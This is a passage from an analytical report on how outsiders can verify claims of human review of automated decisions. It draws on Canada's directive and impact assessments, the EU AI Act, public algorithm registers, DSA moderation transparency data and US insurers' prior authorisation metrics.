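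Under the proposals, someone refused a benefit or service at the higher impact levels would also get an explanation that included "how the system output was used by human officers". Most of the directive concerns systems as a whole, but this explanation would describe one person's case. An applicant who could obtain the record of her case could check the explanation against it. A department that approved the software's refusals without reading them would have to admit this or put something false in writing, though it could fall back on a standard sentence, such as one stating that an officer considered the system's assessment along with other information.

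Another proposal came closer than anything in the 2023 text to producing evidence about reviewers. Departments would document "human overrides of the decision or assessment made by the system", along with complaints and unexpected effects, and use these records to find and correct problems. In the slides for the *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Secretariat listed the proposal among protections for people with disabilities and described it as a duty to document system failures, so overrides would be treated as evidence of software errors. Nobody seems to have considered that a lack of overrides might also reveal something about the officers reviewing the decisions.

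The records could still serve that purpose. The same package would have departments test systems for accuracy before launch, which the 2023 text did not expressly require. If a system's error rate in use stayed close to its error rate in testing, a department could divide the override rate by the error rate to find the largest share of errors that officers could be catching. Outsiders could not do this calculation because the proposal did not require departments to publish either figure.

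The Government of Canada's short summary of the final amendment describes greater transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. It does not mention overrides, so it is unclear whether that duty survived. The Secretariat's page on the AIA indicates that the extent of human involvement still increases with the impact level, and that departments must now approve their AIAs when they update them, as proposed. The AIA has grown from 85 questions in late 2024 to 106.

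### What peer reviewers can see

Peer review is the only step where the directive brings in people from outside the project to examine a system. It starts at level II, so no independent expert has to confirm that a department was right to place a system at level I. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* has the reviewer first check the AIA's answers against the evidence and confirm the level. If the answers look wrong, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with the problem. This guards against the threshold effect described above, since a reviewer can question whether a department has earned its 62nd mitigation point.

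The guide gives reviewers a long list of documents to work from, including staff instructions and training, audit trails, and an account of the points at which people intervene in a decision. Neither this list nor the list of areas to assess mentions override rates or review times. The guide could hardly ask for figures from real use, because the review takes place before launch, when no officer has yet decided a real case with the system's help, except perhaps in a pilot. A peer reviewer can judge whether the department has designed a process in which real review is possible, but not whether officers will carry it out.

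Even so, a reviewer could catch some nominal review before launch by calculating the time per case from planned staffing and expected applications. If officers would have four and a half minutes for a sixty-page file, the reviewer can report that they could not do the review the department is promising. The Secretariat encourages reviewers to comment on matters beyond its list, so they could ask for these numbers.

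The reviewers might not press the point, because the department chooses them and may pay them. The guide lists payment for a review as a possible conflict of interest. It recommends choosing experts from outside the department, avoiding arrangements in which two departments review each other, and documenting any fee. It gives one to three months as an example of how long to allow for a review. The department then writes a response and publishes the report, or a summary if it can justify withholding the rest on grounds such as security or privacy. It is encouraged but not required to publish its response.

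A more basic weakness of the AIA as a check on human review is that the department assesses itself. An official will report that officers read every file if they believe it, or if they would rather not check. An AIA could expose nominal review if a department reported in a later update that its officers had stopped examining cases, but few departments seem likely to volunteer this. The published AIA is more useful as a record of what the department claimed at launch, which an auditor or a court can later compare with what officers did.

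### Reporting and compliance

The directive requires departments to publish information about systems in use, which under the 2023 text meant information on how effective and efficient a system was "in meeting program objectives". Departments also had to document the system's decisions and monitor outcomes. None of these requirements mentioned override rates or review times. A department could have met the publication requirement by reporting shorter waits for applicants, which might mean that officers were spending less time on each file.

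Departments also had little help in deciding what to publish. During the 2024–25 review, more than five years after the directive took effect, the Secretariat's consultation page, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, still listed guidance on this duty as upcoming. If the Secretariat used that guidance to ask for override rates, error rates and the share of cases that officers closed in under a minute, what departments publish under the existing duty could become a good source of evidence without any change to the directive. A department would have some grounds to object that these are not measures of "program objectives", though accuracy is presumably one of those objectives.

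The Open Government Portal held 18 AIAs in April 2024 and 22 in August 2024. These numbers are small beside some 97 institutions, but they don't give a compliance rate, because some institutions may have no system in scope while others have several. Calculating a rate would require a count of all the systems that should have an AIA, which neither the portal nor the directive provides. Canada's federal AI register, covered in the next section, could help identify systems that may need one.

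The first goal in the Secretariat's slides for the fourth review was to "increase and verify" compliance. The Secretariat proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve a summary of how each system is fair, effective and transparent and meets the directive's requirements. The department would send the summary to the Secretariat before launch, and the Secretariat would publish a yearly overview. The proposal numbered this duty 6.5.2. The 2023 text had only 6.5.1, but the current AIA page cites a reporting requirement numbered 6.5.2, so the duty was probably adopted in some form.

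Such a summary usefully makes one named official answerable for its claims. But if it is due before launch, the official is vouching for a plan. A second signature after a year of operation, with figures on what officers did, would be much stronger evidence about human review.

It is also unclear what would happen to a department that ignored the directive. The 2023 text allowed the Treasury Board to use any measure available under the Financial Administration Act, the law on how the federal government manages its money and staff. The fourth review proposed deleting that passage because a broader government policy already covered the same subject. Mabkhout, in a French-language legal article that uses the directive as its example, argues that government directives are not truly legally binding. If so, an applicant refused by a level III system with no human decision-maker might do better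 to argue that the process was unfair under general administrative law than to rely on the directive.

### How the EU's AI Act compares

The EU's AI Act also ties human oversight to risk, but it classifies systems by use rather than by a points score. Its high-risk category includes many systems for recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits, and it covers private companies as well as public bodies. A system with a listed use can still fall outside the category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision's outcome. Suppliers can therefore benefit from describing their software as a minor aid to human judgement, an incentive that Canada's broad scope avoids.

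Article 14 requires the supplier of a system in the category to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the logs that the system generates for at least six months.

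These articles cover more of the five claims than Canada's 2023 text did, particularly information and working authority. But Canada requires a person to make the final decision at levels III and IV, while the AI Act generally requires only that people be able to intervene. A lender could comply with Article 14 and still let software refuse most applicants, although data protection law might prevent this. Neither article requires anyone to publish override rates or review times. The logs could help an inspector, but a record of what the software did may show little about what the reviewer did.

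Regulators and advisers have begun to fill in some of this detail, though their advice is for organisations that already want their oversight to work. In its 2026 checklist, the EDPS calls for "more formalised, robust, and fail-safe" oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter arrangements where it is low. The law firm DLA Piper warns that when volumes are high, a tool meant to support decisions can start making them without anyone noticing. It advises organisations to record and analyse overrides, and suggests that two people check high-stakes decisions.

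The Act's high-risk duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Parliament approved the amendments postponing these duties on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. The amendments will also let the European Commission exempt products from particular provisions where other EU laws give at least as much protection, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). Until December 2027, someone who doubts a European lender's promise of human review will have to rely on data protection law.

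## Public registers of algorithms and what they say about human review

People can question an organisation's promise of human review only if they know that it uses software to decide cases. Governments publish algorithm registers partly for this reason. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched two of the first in 2020, and national governments followed, though few require their agencies to take part. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, cite a survey of 36 countries by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Governments in 35 of them used AI, but only three countries had a compulsory list of those uses, and another ten had a voluntary one.

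Das and Guha also compared 8,368 entries covering 72 countries. Every register gave each system's name and the body responsible for it, and most described what the system does. Information that would help someone challenge a decision was much rarer. Only the US register had a field for how to appeal, and only the Dutch and US registers had one for risks. Agencies also leave fields empty, and US agencies had filled in an average of 55% of the information their form provides for.

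The table compares four national registers. The Canadian count dates from November 2025, and the others are the latest that Das and Guha found in mid-2026.

| Register | Legal force | Entries | Information about human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Voluntary | 1,507 | Entries can describe the part that staff play in a decision |
| United Kingdom | Government policy, compulsory for central departments and some other bodies, with no penalty | 133 | Fields for the decisions people take, the information they receive and the training they need |
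| Canada | Federal transparency commitment | 409 | No separate field |
| United States | Act of Congress and executive order | 3,611 | Fields on operator training, safeguards and appeals, but only for high-impact systems |

All four registers cover public bodies. The man whose bank refused him a loan could not look up the bank's software, because Europe has no register of private companies' AI systems. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, but suppliers will register their products there before selling them, when they cannot know how a particular bank will staff its reviews.

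### Who writes the entries, and who checks them

The organisation that uses a system normally writes the entry. In the Netherlands it fills in a web form, and the entry goes online as soon as the organisation's own editor releases it, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Release notes* (2024). Suppliers have provided templates for their products, at first mainly for software that municipalities buy. Templates save work, but a supplier doesn't know how many caseworkers a city employs or how long they have for each file. If the city leaves a template's sentence about human review unchanged, it is in effect publishing a promise that the supplier wrote.

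British departments complete records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a framework for publishing information about tools used in decisions that affect the public (UK government, 2023). The ATRS began as a voluntary scheme in 2021 and became compulsory for central departments and some other bodies in February 2024, though no statute requires it. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, found that a senior official in each organisation is responsible for the accuracy of its records, but that nobody outside the organisation verifies them. A department that publishes nothing faces no formal consequence. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2022 that a reliable register would need regular review of its entries and a penalty for missing or incomplete ones.

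China has much stronger checks. Companies there must register public-facing algorithms before launch, and regulators can keep a service off the market if they reject its technical documents. But the public sees only a short summary, and Pi and colleagues doubt whether the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions. Even if they could, the documents would not show whether human reviewers read their files.

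Many systems are missing from the registers. When the Dutch register held about 1,000 entries, more than half of the country's municipalities and over three-quarters of its independent administrative bodies had registered nothing. Organisations had assessed the effects on fundamental rights for only 5% of the registered algorithms. The Dutch data protection authority gave these figures in a statement, republished by Privacy-Web, that called for a legal duty to register. The register has since grown by half, but the extra entries may have come from organisations that were already taking part.

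The British register started smaller but has grown faster. It had fewer than ten records in 2022 and just over 50 in May 2025, when the UK government published *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

Das and Guha checked how complete national registers are by comparing them with Public Sector Tech Watch, a separate catalogue of government AI that mainly covers Europe. They could match only nine of the catalogue's 168 Dutch uses to the Dutch register, and six of its 135 UK uses to the UK register. A system's absence from a register therefore seems to be weak evidence that the government doesn't use it. These figures don't measure compliance, because some of the unmatched uses may have been registered under different names or fallen outside a register's scope.

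US law requires federal agencies to list their AI systems, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it reviewed.

Canada's register covers 42 of the more than 200 organisations in the federal government. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, found no entry under the name Chinook, a tool the immigration department has used to process visa and permit applications, so an applicant couldn't search for it by name to learn what officers do with it. The register could still help people look for systems that lack an algorithmic impact assessment. By one count the study cites, the government had published assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, though many may not need one.

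### Which of the five claims the forms cover

Of the four forms, the British one covers human review most fully. An early version, the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency data standard*, has one field for "the decisions that people take in the overall process, including human review options", another for the information the tool gives the decision-maker, and a third for the training staff need. A department that completed all three properly would tell readers a good deal about the information reviewers have and something about their authority.

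None of these three fields covers review time or shows whether reviewers use judgement, and departments answer in their own words. A department could write that a trained officer considers the output and makes the final decision, whether that officer spends twenty minutes or twenty seconds on a case. The government rewrote the prompts in 2025 to make them clearer, which should make the answers more readable but will not make them easier to verify.

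In 2024 only, the US form had a more direct question. Agencies had to state whether a system could act without direct human involvement, and for more than 60% of entries they answered that it could not. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) compared three yearly releases in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* and found that the government dropped the question from the 2025 form. The answers were self-reported, but a journalist or a court could have held an agency to a "no".

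The 2025 form has a question about whether operators receive sufficient and regular training, but only for high-impact systems (those that significantly affect people's rights or safety). Agencies reported established training for 18.1% of these. The Department of Justice reported that training was in progress for all of its systems, and the Department of Veterans Affairs left every answer blank. Agencies with established training did not describe what operators learned about interpreting or overriding outputs.

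An agency can avoid such questions by reclassifying a system. The researchers traced 272 systems that agencies classed in 2024 as affecting rights or safety. In 2025, 44 of them were no longer in the top category, so their agencies no longer had to report on impact assessments, monitoring or appeals. Agencies moved 28 of the 44 straight to the lowest category, which requires no justification, and gave none for 18 of them.

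The other 16 went into an intermediate category for systems that the government presumes to be high-impact but the agency considers not to be. Agencies must give a reason for placing a system in this category. The Department of Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries there, to the effect that the output is not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. This is a claim about human review, because it means that staff base those decisions mainly on something else. The department did not describe how staff weigh the output of any particular system.

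### What agencies write about their reviewers

In the Canadian study, Das and colleagues coded all 409 entries by hand, noting what agencies had written about the software, the organisation around it and the judgement of staff. Government employees are the intended users of about 86% of the systems, so what they do with the output matters in most entries. Some entries state that people make the final decision, but agencies rarely described how staff learn to interpret outputs or recognise failures.

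The border agency, for example, uses SSAName3 to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The system draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other in the register, and produces ranked matches for officers. The agency's entry leaves unclear whether officers may ignore a flag or whether it automatically triggers screening. If it does trigger screening, the software selects whom to screen before an officer gets involved.

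The study has two limitations. One researcher did the initial coding and the others settled disagreements in discussion, without measuring how often independent coders would have agreed. The form also gave agencies no field for training or review, so the missing information is poor evidence that they neglect either. The Department of Veterans Affairs' blank answers are stronger evidence about training, because the US form did have a question about it.

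A Dutch city's entry for a program called Avola has more detail. Avola applies the written rules of welfare law to an applicant's data and advises caseworkers on whether the person qualifies for benefits. According to the entry, it makes no decisions automatically, and the caseworker has the final say. The city also lists the data and laws involved, explains how to complain, and answers "yes" when asked whether it has assessed the effects on privacy and on fundamental rights. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined the entry with eight participants from the city, an ombudsman's office and civil society groups, but did not name the city.

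The city's statement may well be true, but the entry leaves a reader with something to check on each of the five claims.

| Claim | What a reader of the Avola entry would still need to find out |
|---|---|
| A person saw the case | Whether caseworkers examine every application, including those where Avola's answer looks obvious |
| Information | Whether a caseworker can tell when Avola has used out-of-date data |
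| Time | How many applications a caseworker handles in a day |
| Authority | How often caseworkers depart from Avola's advice, and what happens when they do |
| Judgement | How often Avola is wrong, and what share of its errors caseworkers catch |

A participant from a civil society group pointed out that the entry could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. Caseworkers might be short of time, or reluctant to disagree with Avola because they would have to write a justification for quality assurance staff to check. The researchers did not observe caseworkers at work, so they could not confirm this. They learned from an interview that the city gives a complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case, so an applicant who complains about a refusal may have it reviewed by the person who made it.

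In 2022 two British police forces, Hampshire and Thames Valley, published a record for DARAT, a planned tool for assessing domestic abuse. It is unclear from the record whether anyone uses the tool. The forces described it as helping officers "effectively grade the risk of future harmful incidents of domestic abuse", which implies that an officer sets the grade. The record includes the data sources and 46 risk factors. To verify the officer's role, a reader would need to know whether officers see which factors produced a grade, whether they can change it, and how long they have to consider it.

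The forces had also promised to add an impact assessment before using DARAT. By 2025 they had neither done so nor updated the record in any other way. Pi and colleagues knew the project was on hold only from Amnesty International's reporting. Someone relying on the record would have been checking the human review of a tool that no officer was using.

### Entries that change without explanation

Under the ATRS, organisations must update a record after any substantive change, including a change to the wider process in which staff use the tool. Halving the number of reviewers would arguably require an update under the ATRS, but probably not under Canada's directive. However, the organisation decides which changes are substantive and has no fixed deadline for updating the record.

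In the US, each yearly release of the register replaces the one before. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs compared a system called Nediser to a junior radiologist who drafts reports for a senior radiologist to review. In 2025 it wrote that the system "always requires human in the loop". The newer wording sounds firmer but is less informative, because the earlier comparison at least suggested who the reviewer was and what they looked at.

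The Department of Homeland Security made more serious changes to its entry for Hurricane Score, which can lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for the people it scores. The 2024 entry mentioned false positives and bias, and reported an established way to contest an outcome. The 2025 entry left out bias, called the score "one of many factors", and stated that the law rules out an appeal. The department did not explain any of these changes. It retired the system in July 2026.

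Comparing releases of a register can reveal more than reading the latest one, but it takes a lot of work. The US inventories have no permanent identifiers, so Das and colleagues had to match entries by title, description and office, partly by hand. Even a clear change in wording doesn't show that reviewers have started behaving differently, but it gives an outsider a specific question to put to the agency.

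### Has a register entry ever exposed nominal review?

None of these studies reports that a register entry led anyone to discover nominal review. The researchers were not looking for such cases, so some may exist, but probably only a few, because an agency whose staff approve everything without reading it would write much the same entry as one whose staff review carefully.

Amnesty International UK's 2025 investigation of police algorithms came closest to exposing sham human review. Pi and colleagues cite it as a case of a civil society group using ATRS records to scrutinise the government, but they do not report that it found reviewers approving outputs without reading them. The investigation did correct the impression that DARAT's record gave.

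People who might follow up an entry don't seem to find registers very helpful. Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, analysed 33 policy documents and interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands, some from public organisations that publish registers and others from oversight authorities and watchdog groups. She found that organisations disclose selectively, and that neither the authorities nor the watchdogs currently find the registers useful. In 2024, Rotterdam's Court of Auditors could not tell whom the city's register was meant to inform.

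Registers may make nominal review harder to notice. An ombudsman's researcher who took part in the Avola study thought the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". A welfare applicant who reads that a caseworker always has the final say may see no reason to ask how that caseworker works. That would be a drawback, though none of these studies measured how entries affect applicants' willingness to complain.

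### The case for registers as a starting point

The best argument for registers is that they tell people what to ask for. In a small example from the Avola study, the city had recorded in the register that it had assessed the system's effects on fundamental rights, but had not published the assessment. De Troya and colleagues were able to read it with help from municipal staff. The form required the city to state how it measured errors, and the city had written that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

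This answer does not prove that the review is nominal, and the researchers found no evidence that the city had violated anyone's rights. Software that applies fixed legal rules may make few errors when its data are correct, but one of the ombudsman's researchers had raised the risk of out-of-date data. Because the city doesn't measure Avola's errors, it cannot know what share of them its caseworkers catch, and its claim that caseworkers are a safeguard against those errors is untested. The register entry contained none of this, but it did show that an assessment existed and could be requested.

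A resident, or more likely a journalist or an advocacy group, could then file a freedom of information request asking how many applications Avola assessed last year, how many caseworkers handled them, how often those caseworkers departed from its advice, and what instructions they had for doing so. Without the register entry, the requester might not know the program's name, and an official could more easily reject a vague request about "algorithms" as too broad. One civil society participant thought such requests would be a high barrier for ordinary citizens, so this route depends on specialists, and Nieuwenhuizen's interviews suggest that few are using it yet.

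A register entry, like a published impact assessment, also records what an organisation promised at a particular date, as long as earlier versions remain available. The Dutch register's website has a daily web archive, so a reader can in principle look up what an organisation used to claim.

Registers may do more good inside the organisations that publish them. Nieuwenhuizen describes a potential disciplining effect, and concludes that Dutch registers are not yet a meaningful tool for transparency but are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for public organisations. An official who has to describe the human decisions in a process must find out what they are. If staff are only clicking through a list, the organisation might fix the problem before publishing anything. The public would never hear of it, so the lack of known exposures doesn't show whether registers affect nominal review.

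Better forms would make the next request easier to write. In the US study, Das and colleagues recommend that agencies record the stage at which a person reviews the output, the evidence and time that person gets, their training, their power to reject the output, and the ways to contest the result. This would address every claim except judgement. Agencies would still be describing themselves, so the most useful additions would be numbers, such as cases per reviewer per day. Numbers are harder to replace with a stock sentence, and outsiders can compare them with staffing records. Canada has an early chance to include them in its second register, which is due by the end of 2026 and will replace the first.

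## Figures that law requires organisations to report

Register entries consist mostly of agencies' written descriptions of themselves. A few laws require organisations to report figures, which outsiders can add up and compare. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on measuring the quality of content moderation, describes the EU's reporting rules for online platforms as the most developed. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), large platforms must report how many moderators they have and how often their automated tools make mistakes. They must also send a record of each restriction they impose to a public database.

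### What the Digital Services Act asks for

Article 17 of the DSA requires a platform to write a statement of reasons when it removes a post, suspends an account or makes content harder to find. Under Article 24(5), the platform must send the statement to a European Commission database "without undue delay". The database opened in September 2023 for platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU, and the duty has covered other online platforms since February 2024. Earlier transparency reports gave totals for six months or more, and Kaushal and colleagues point out in *Automated Transparency* (2024) that outsiders could learn little from them about individual decisions.

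Several of the database's fields bear on human review.

| Field | What the platform enters | What an outsider can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Yes or no | Whether the platform attributes the discovery to software |
| Automated decision | Not, partially or fully automated | Whether the platform claims that a person took part |
| Date of the content | The day a user posted it, or opened the account | With the next field, how long the item was up before the platform acted |
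| Date of the restriction | The day it took effect | Whether decisions bunch on certain days or drop off at weekends |
| Type of content | Text, image, video, AI-generated media and so on | Whether the platform filled in the form with care |

None of these fields shows how long a moderator spent on an item. The dates give delays in days, so a twenty-second review and a six-hour one look the same.

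The database also leaves out moderators' decisions to keep content up. If software flags a holiday photograph as pornography and a moderator reviews it and leaves it up, the moderator has overridden the software, but the platform sends no record because it has restricted nothing. Nobody can therefore calculate an override rate from the database.

Platforms also publish periodic reports with totals. According to the instructions that Lexaris reproduces, Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report figures on the people who moderate content for EU users, along with their qualifications, languages, training and support. Article 15 also requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" for automated tools, and the largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language.

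For the first two years, each platform laid out its report in its own way. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced standard templates and required platforms to collect data in the new form from 1 July 2025. The first harmonised reports were due in early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*. The templates were meant to fix inconsistent reporting, which had made it hard to compare services, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect*.

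### X's purely human decisions

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. X, formerly Twitter, made the strongest claim of human decision-making, marking all of its roughly 466,400 records as free of automation in both detection and decision. According to the dates X submitted, it also restricted every item on the day it was posted.

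For X's figures to be true, someone would have had to find every item, and a moderator would have had to decide on it, on the day it was posted. Trujillo and colleagues judged this combination of speed and manual work very implausible. TikTok, the next fastest, acted on the same day in 89% of cases, but it classed 92% of its records as fully automated.

X's transparency report also contradicted its records. For 28 August to 20 October 2023, X reported that it had automated 36.5% of its 56,000 actions on content and 74.3% of its roughly 2 million actions on accounts. It also said that software sometimes acted on a post without a moderator.

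The contradiction is weaker evidence than it seems, because X's report and the database may describe different decisions. The only records X has sent to the database concern illegal content that, it says, other people reported. The database may therefore lack X's automated enforcement of its own rules. There were also few enough records for people to handle. X submitted about 4,660 a day on average, so 26 moderators working six hours each could have spent two minutes on every one.

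The dates are much harder to explain, unless they are wrong. They may well be, because X also classed 99.8% of the items as synthetic media, meaning AI-generated content. If X filled in that field carelessly, it may have been equally careless with the dates and the automation fields.

X's records are therefore almost certainly unreliable, but they show little about how its moderators worked. X may have labelled software's decisions as human ones, or entered the wrong dates for decisions that people made. Neither would be nominal review in the usual sense. Moderators could have produced the same records whether they approved every flag without looking or read every post carefully.

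X does not appear to have answered the researchers publicly. During the same period, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X over possible breaches of the DSA, including in its content moderation.

### Other platforms' claims

Four other platforms also gave one picture of automation in the database and another in their reports.

| Platform | In the database, September 2023 to January 2024 | In its own report for part of 2023 |
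|---|---|---|
| Facebook | No fully automated decisions; nearly all partially automated | Removed 93.94% of content automatically |
| Instagram | No fully automated decisions; nearly all partially automated | Removed 98.44% of content automatically |
| LinkedIn | Software detected 85% of the content | Software detected 99% of the content |
| TikTok | Automated 95% of removals, leaving out advertisements | Automated 45% of removals, leaving out advertisements |

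Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, wrote in its reports that technology detects and removes most violating content automatically, but it called the same decisions "partially automated" in the database. Meta has people check the software's accuracy against current content, and Trujillo and colleagues suggest that it may count these checks as human involvement. Under the ICO's draft guidance, such spot checks would not count as human involvement in each decision. Trujillo and colleagues think Meta should have classed at least some of its decisions as fully automated.

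TikTok's figures differ in the other direction, with far more human decisions in the report than in the database. The report covered only September 2023, so the two sources overlap by just six days. A change in TikTok's methods that autumn could explain the difference, but only if it was a large one.

The volume of YouTube's restrictions was suspicious. On a typical day the platform restricted about 113,000 items. On 5 October 2023 it restricted 732,400, nearly all of them advertisements, and attributed the decisions to people. On each of three days in mid-December it restricted more than 1.25 million items, and for most of those it reported that software had found them but people had decided to restrict them.

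The researchers found the October figure implausible, and a team could hardly work six times as fast for a day without skipping something. But a moderator may take down thousands of advertisements at once by banning one advertiser. If that happened, YouTube's records would be accurate even though nobody had looked at most of the advertisements. A volume test would be more reliable if each record had a field showing whether the platform applied the decision in bulk.

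In LinkedIn's records, restrictions fell sharply at weekends and over the holidays and peaked in midweek, as one would expect from human work. The researchers attribute this partly to fewer moderators being on duty. They also note that people use LinkedIn mostly on working days, so there is less to moderate at weekends. An outsider would need to know how many posts were waiting for review on a Saturday to separate the two explanations.

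### What the harmonised reports changed

Standard templates have made the contradictions easier to find, but platforms have not resolved them. For the same eight platforms, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first harmonised reports with 630 million database records from the second half of 2025 and found substantial inconsistencies for all eight.

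X still recorded nearly all its decisions as made by people on the day the content appeared, and still classed nearly all the content as synthetic media. It submitted about 220,000 records in six months, with none on 52 days. In its report for the same period, it counted 20.9 million actions taken on its own initiative against content that broke its rules. The report was more detailed and consistent than the records, so the researchers suspected that separate teams prepare the two.

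Facebook and Instagram again reported extensive automation but classed no recorded decision as fully automated. YouTube and LinkedIn disclosed far more automation in their reports than in the database. Even for advertisements, where YouTube's totals in the two sources nearly matched, the shares attributed to software differed widely.

Pinterest is another doubtful case. It told the database that people had found the content and that the decision was partially automated in 99% of its 169 million records, or about 919,000 restrictions a day, while its report gave very high levels of full automation. There may be an innocent explanation, because Pinterest acted on half of the items more than a year after they were posted. If a moderator rejects one image and software then removes every old copy, "partially automated" fairly describes each removal, though the users who posted the copies get no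 individual review.

The 2026 study cannot determine which of a platform's two accounts is right, as its researchers acknowledge. The differences might come from errors, different ways of counting or different readings of the same rule. The researchers ask the Commission to define "solely", "partially" and "non-automated", and to run automatic checks on every report before publication. Definitions would help with Meta and Pinterest, but for X, someone would have to compare the records with the platform's internal logs. Tessa and colleagues had already proposed this kind of check in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025).

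### Published error rates and staff numbers

The harmonised reports include an error rate for the software, which outsiders need to interpret an override rate. The template includes three measures. Accuracy is the share of all the software's decisions that were right. Precision is the share of the items it removed that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that it removed. One minus precision is the error rate among removals. By the platforms' own figures for late 2025, about 4% of Facebook's automatic removals and about 14% of YouTube's were mistakes, excluding advertisements.

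If Facebook also published how many automatic removals its moderators reversed without a complaint, anyone could calculate an upper limit on the share of mistakes the moderators catch. The DSA does not require that number, and the duty to report error rates does not cover decisions that moderators make themselves.

The three measures can mislead when read separately. YouTube reported accuracy of 98.9% for user content but recall of 0.15%, so the software missed nearly everything it should have removed. Both figures can be true if rule-breaking content is rare. If 1.1% of items broke the rules, software that removed nothing would still be 98.9% accurate. YouTube's recall for advertisements was 99.96%, and the contrast led Trujillo and colleagues to question whether the figures are comparable.

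Few platforms supplied what the template required. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke theirs down by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said that it generally doesn't track the language of content, or can't because of the type of content. That explanation is reasonable for photographs, but without figures by language, nobody can check whether Snapchat's software makes more mistakes in Latvian than in German.

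Figures on moderators' languages matter because a person who cannot read a post cannot review it. A platform that had three Latvian-speaking moderators and restricted thousands of Latvian posts a day would have trouble defending a claim of human review. But the platforms count a moderator once for each language, so adding up the figures for each language overstates the size of the team. X listed more English-proficient moderators than it had moderators in total. Meta listed all of its moderators as proficient in English and noted that some of those who work in Spanish and Portuguese also handle content from outside the EU.

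YouTube reported 6,024 moderators whose work does not depend on language, and gave no details about them. If they all worked six hours every day, they would have nearly eight minutes for each of the platform's 51.9 million recorded restrictions. This figure overstates the time per item by an unknown amount, because moderators also examine items that they leave up, which never enter the database.

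### Waiting times in American health insurance

American health insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning that a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. Four in ten insured adults with a chronic condition call it their biggest health care burden apart from cost, according to KFF's *Insurers' Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* (2026). A 2024 rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes, makes many insurers publish yearly figures on their prior authorisation decisions.

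According to CMS's *New and Revised Prior Authorization Metrics for Non-Drug Items and Services* (2026), the rule covers private plans under Medicare (the programme for older people), Medicaid and children's health programmes, and insurers that sell through the federal marketplace. They had to post their 2025 figures by 31 March 2026. The figures include approval and denial rates, response times and the share of denials overturned on appeal, but exclude prescription drugs.

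KFF's later analysis, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, collected the figures from the largest insurers. Private Medicare plans denied 12% of requests, Medicaid managed care plans 14% and marketplace insurers 18%, according to the summary in Becker's *Where prior authorization stands*. The figures combine all medical items and services, so a single rate may cover both wheelchairs and brain scans. They also do not separate requests that software assessed from the rest. An insurer that denies 18% of requests may have careless reviewers, strict rules or many unsuitable requests.

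The response times measure how long requests wait for an answer, not how long anyone spends reviewing them, so a median of three days could include reviews of ten seconds. A very short wait is more informative, because nobody can spend longer reviewing a request than the insurer took to answer it. If the median denial took four minutes, at least half of the denials had four minutes of review or less. Such short waits should be visible in the published figures, because insurers must give a median of less than a day in hours and may not round it to "0 days", according to CMS's *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting Overview Template*. But if an insurer approves simple requests automatically and combines approvals with denials, its median may be short even though its doctors read every file they reject. Reporting response times for denials separately would prevent automatic approvals from lowering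 the median.

The first figures were also hard to use. KFF had trouble finding them on insurers' websites, and some insurers spread them over several pages, as Becker's reported in *Public prior authorization data short on insight*. CMS recommends giving counts as well as percentages but does not require insurers to use its template. In April 2026, it proposed new and revised metrics.

### What appeals reveal about the first review

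An overturned denial looks like evidence that the first reviewer made a mistake. Write a for the share of denials that patients or doctors appeal, and v for the share of those appeals that succeed. If the appeal decisions are all correct, the share w of denials that were wrong lies between two limits:

a·v ≤ w ≤ 1 − a·(1 − v)

Suppose an insurer denies 100,000 requests, 10,000 people appeal and 8,000 of them win. The overturn rate is 80%, but the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 8% to 98%, because the appeals confirmed only 2,000 denials and nobody has rechecked the 90,000 that weren't appealed.

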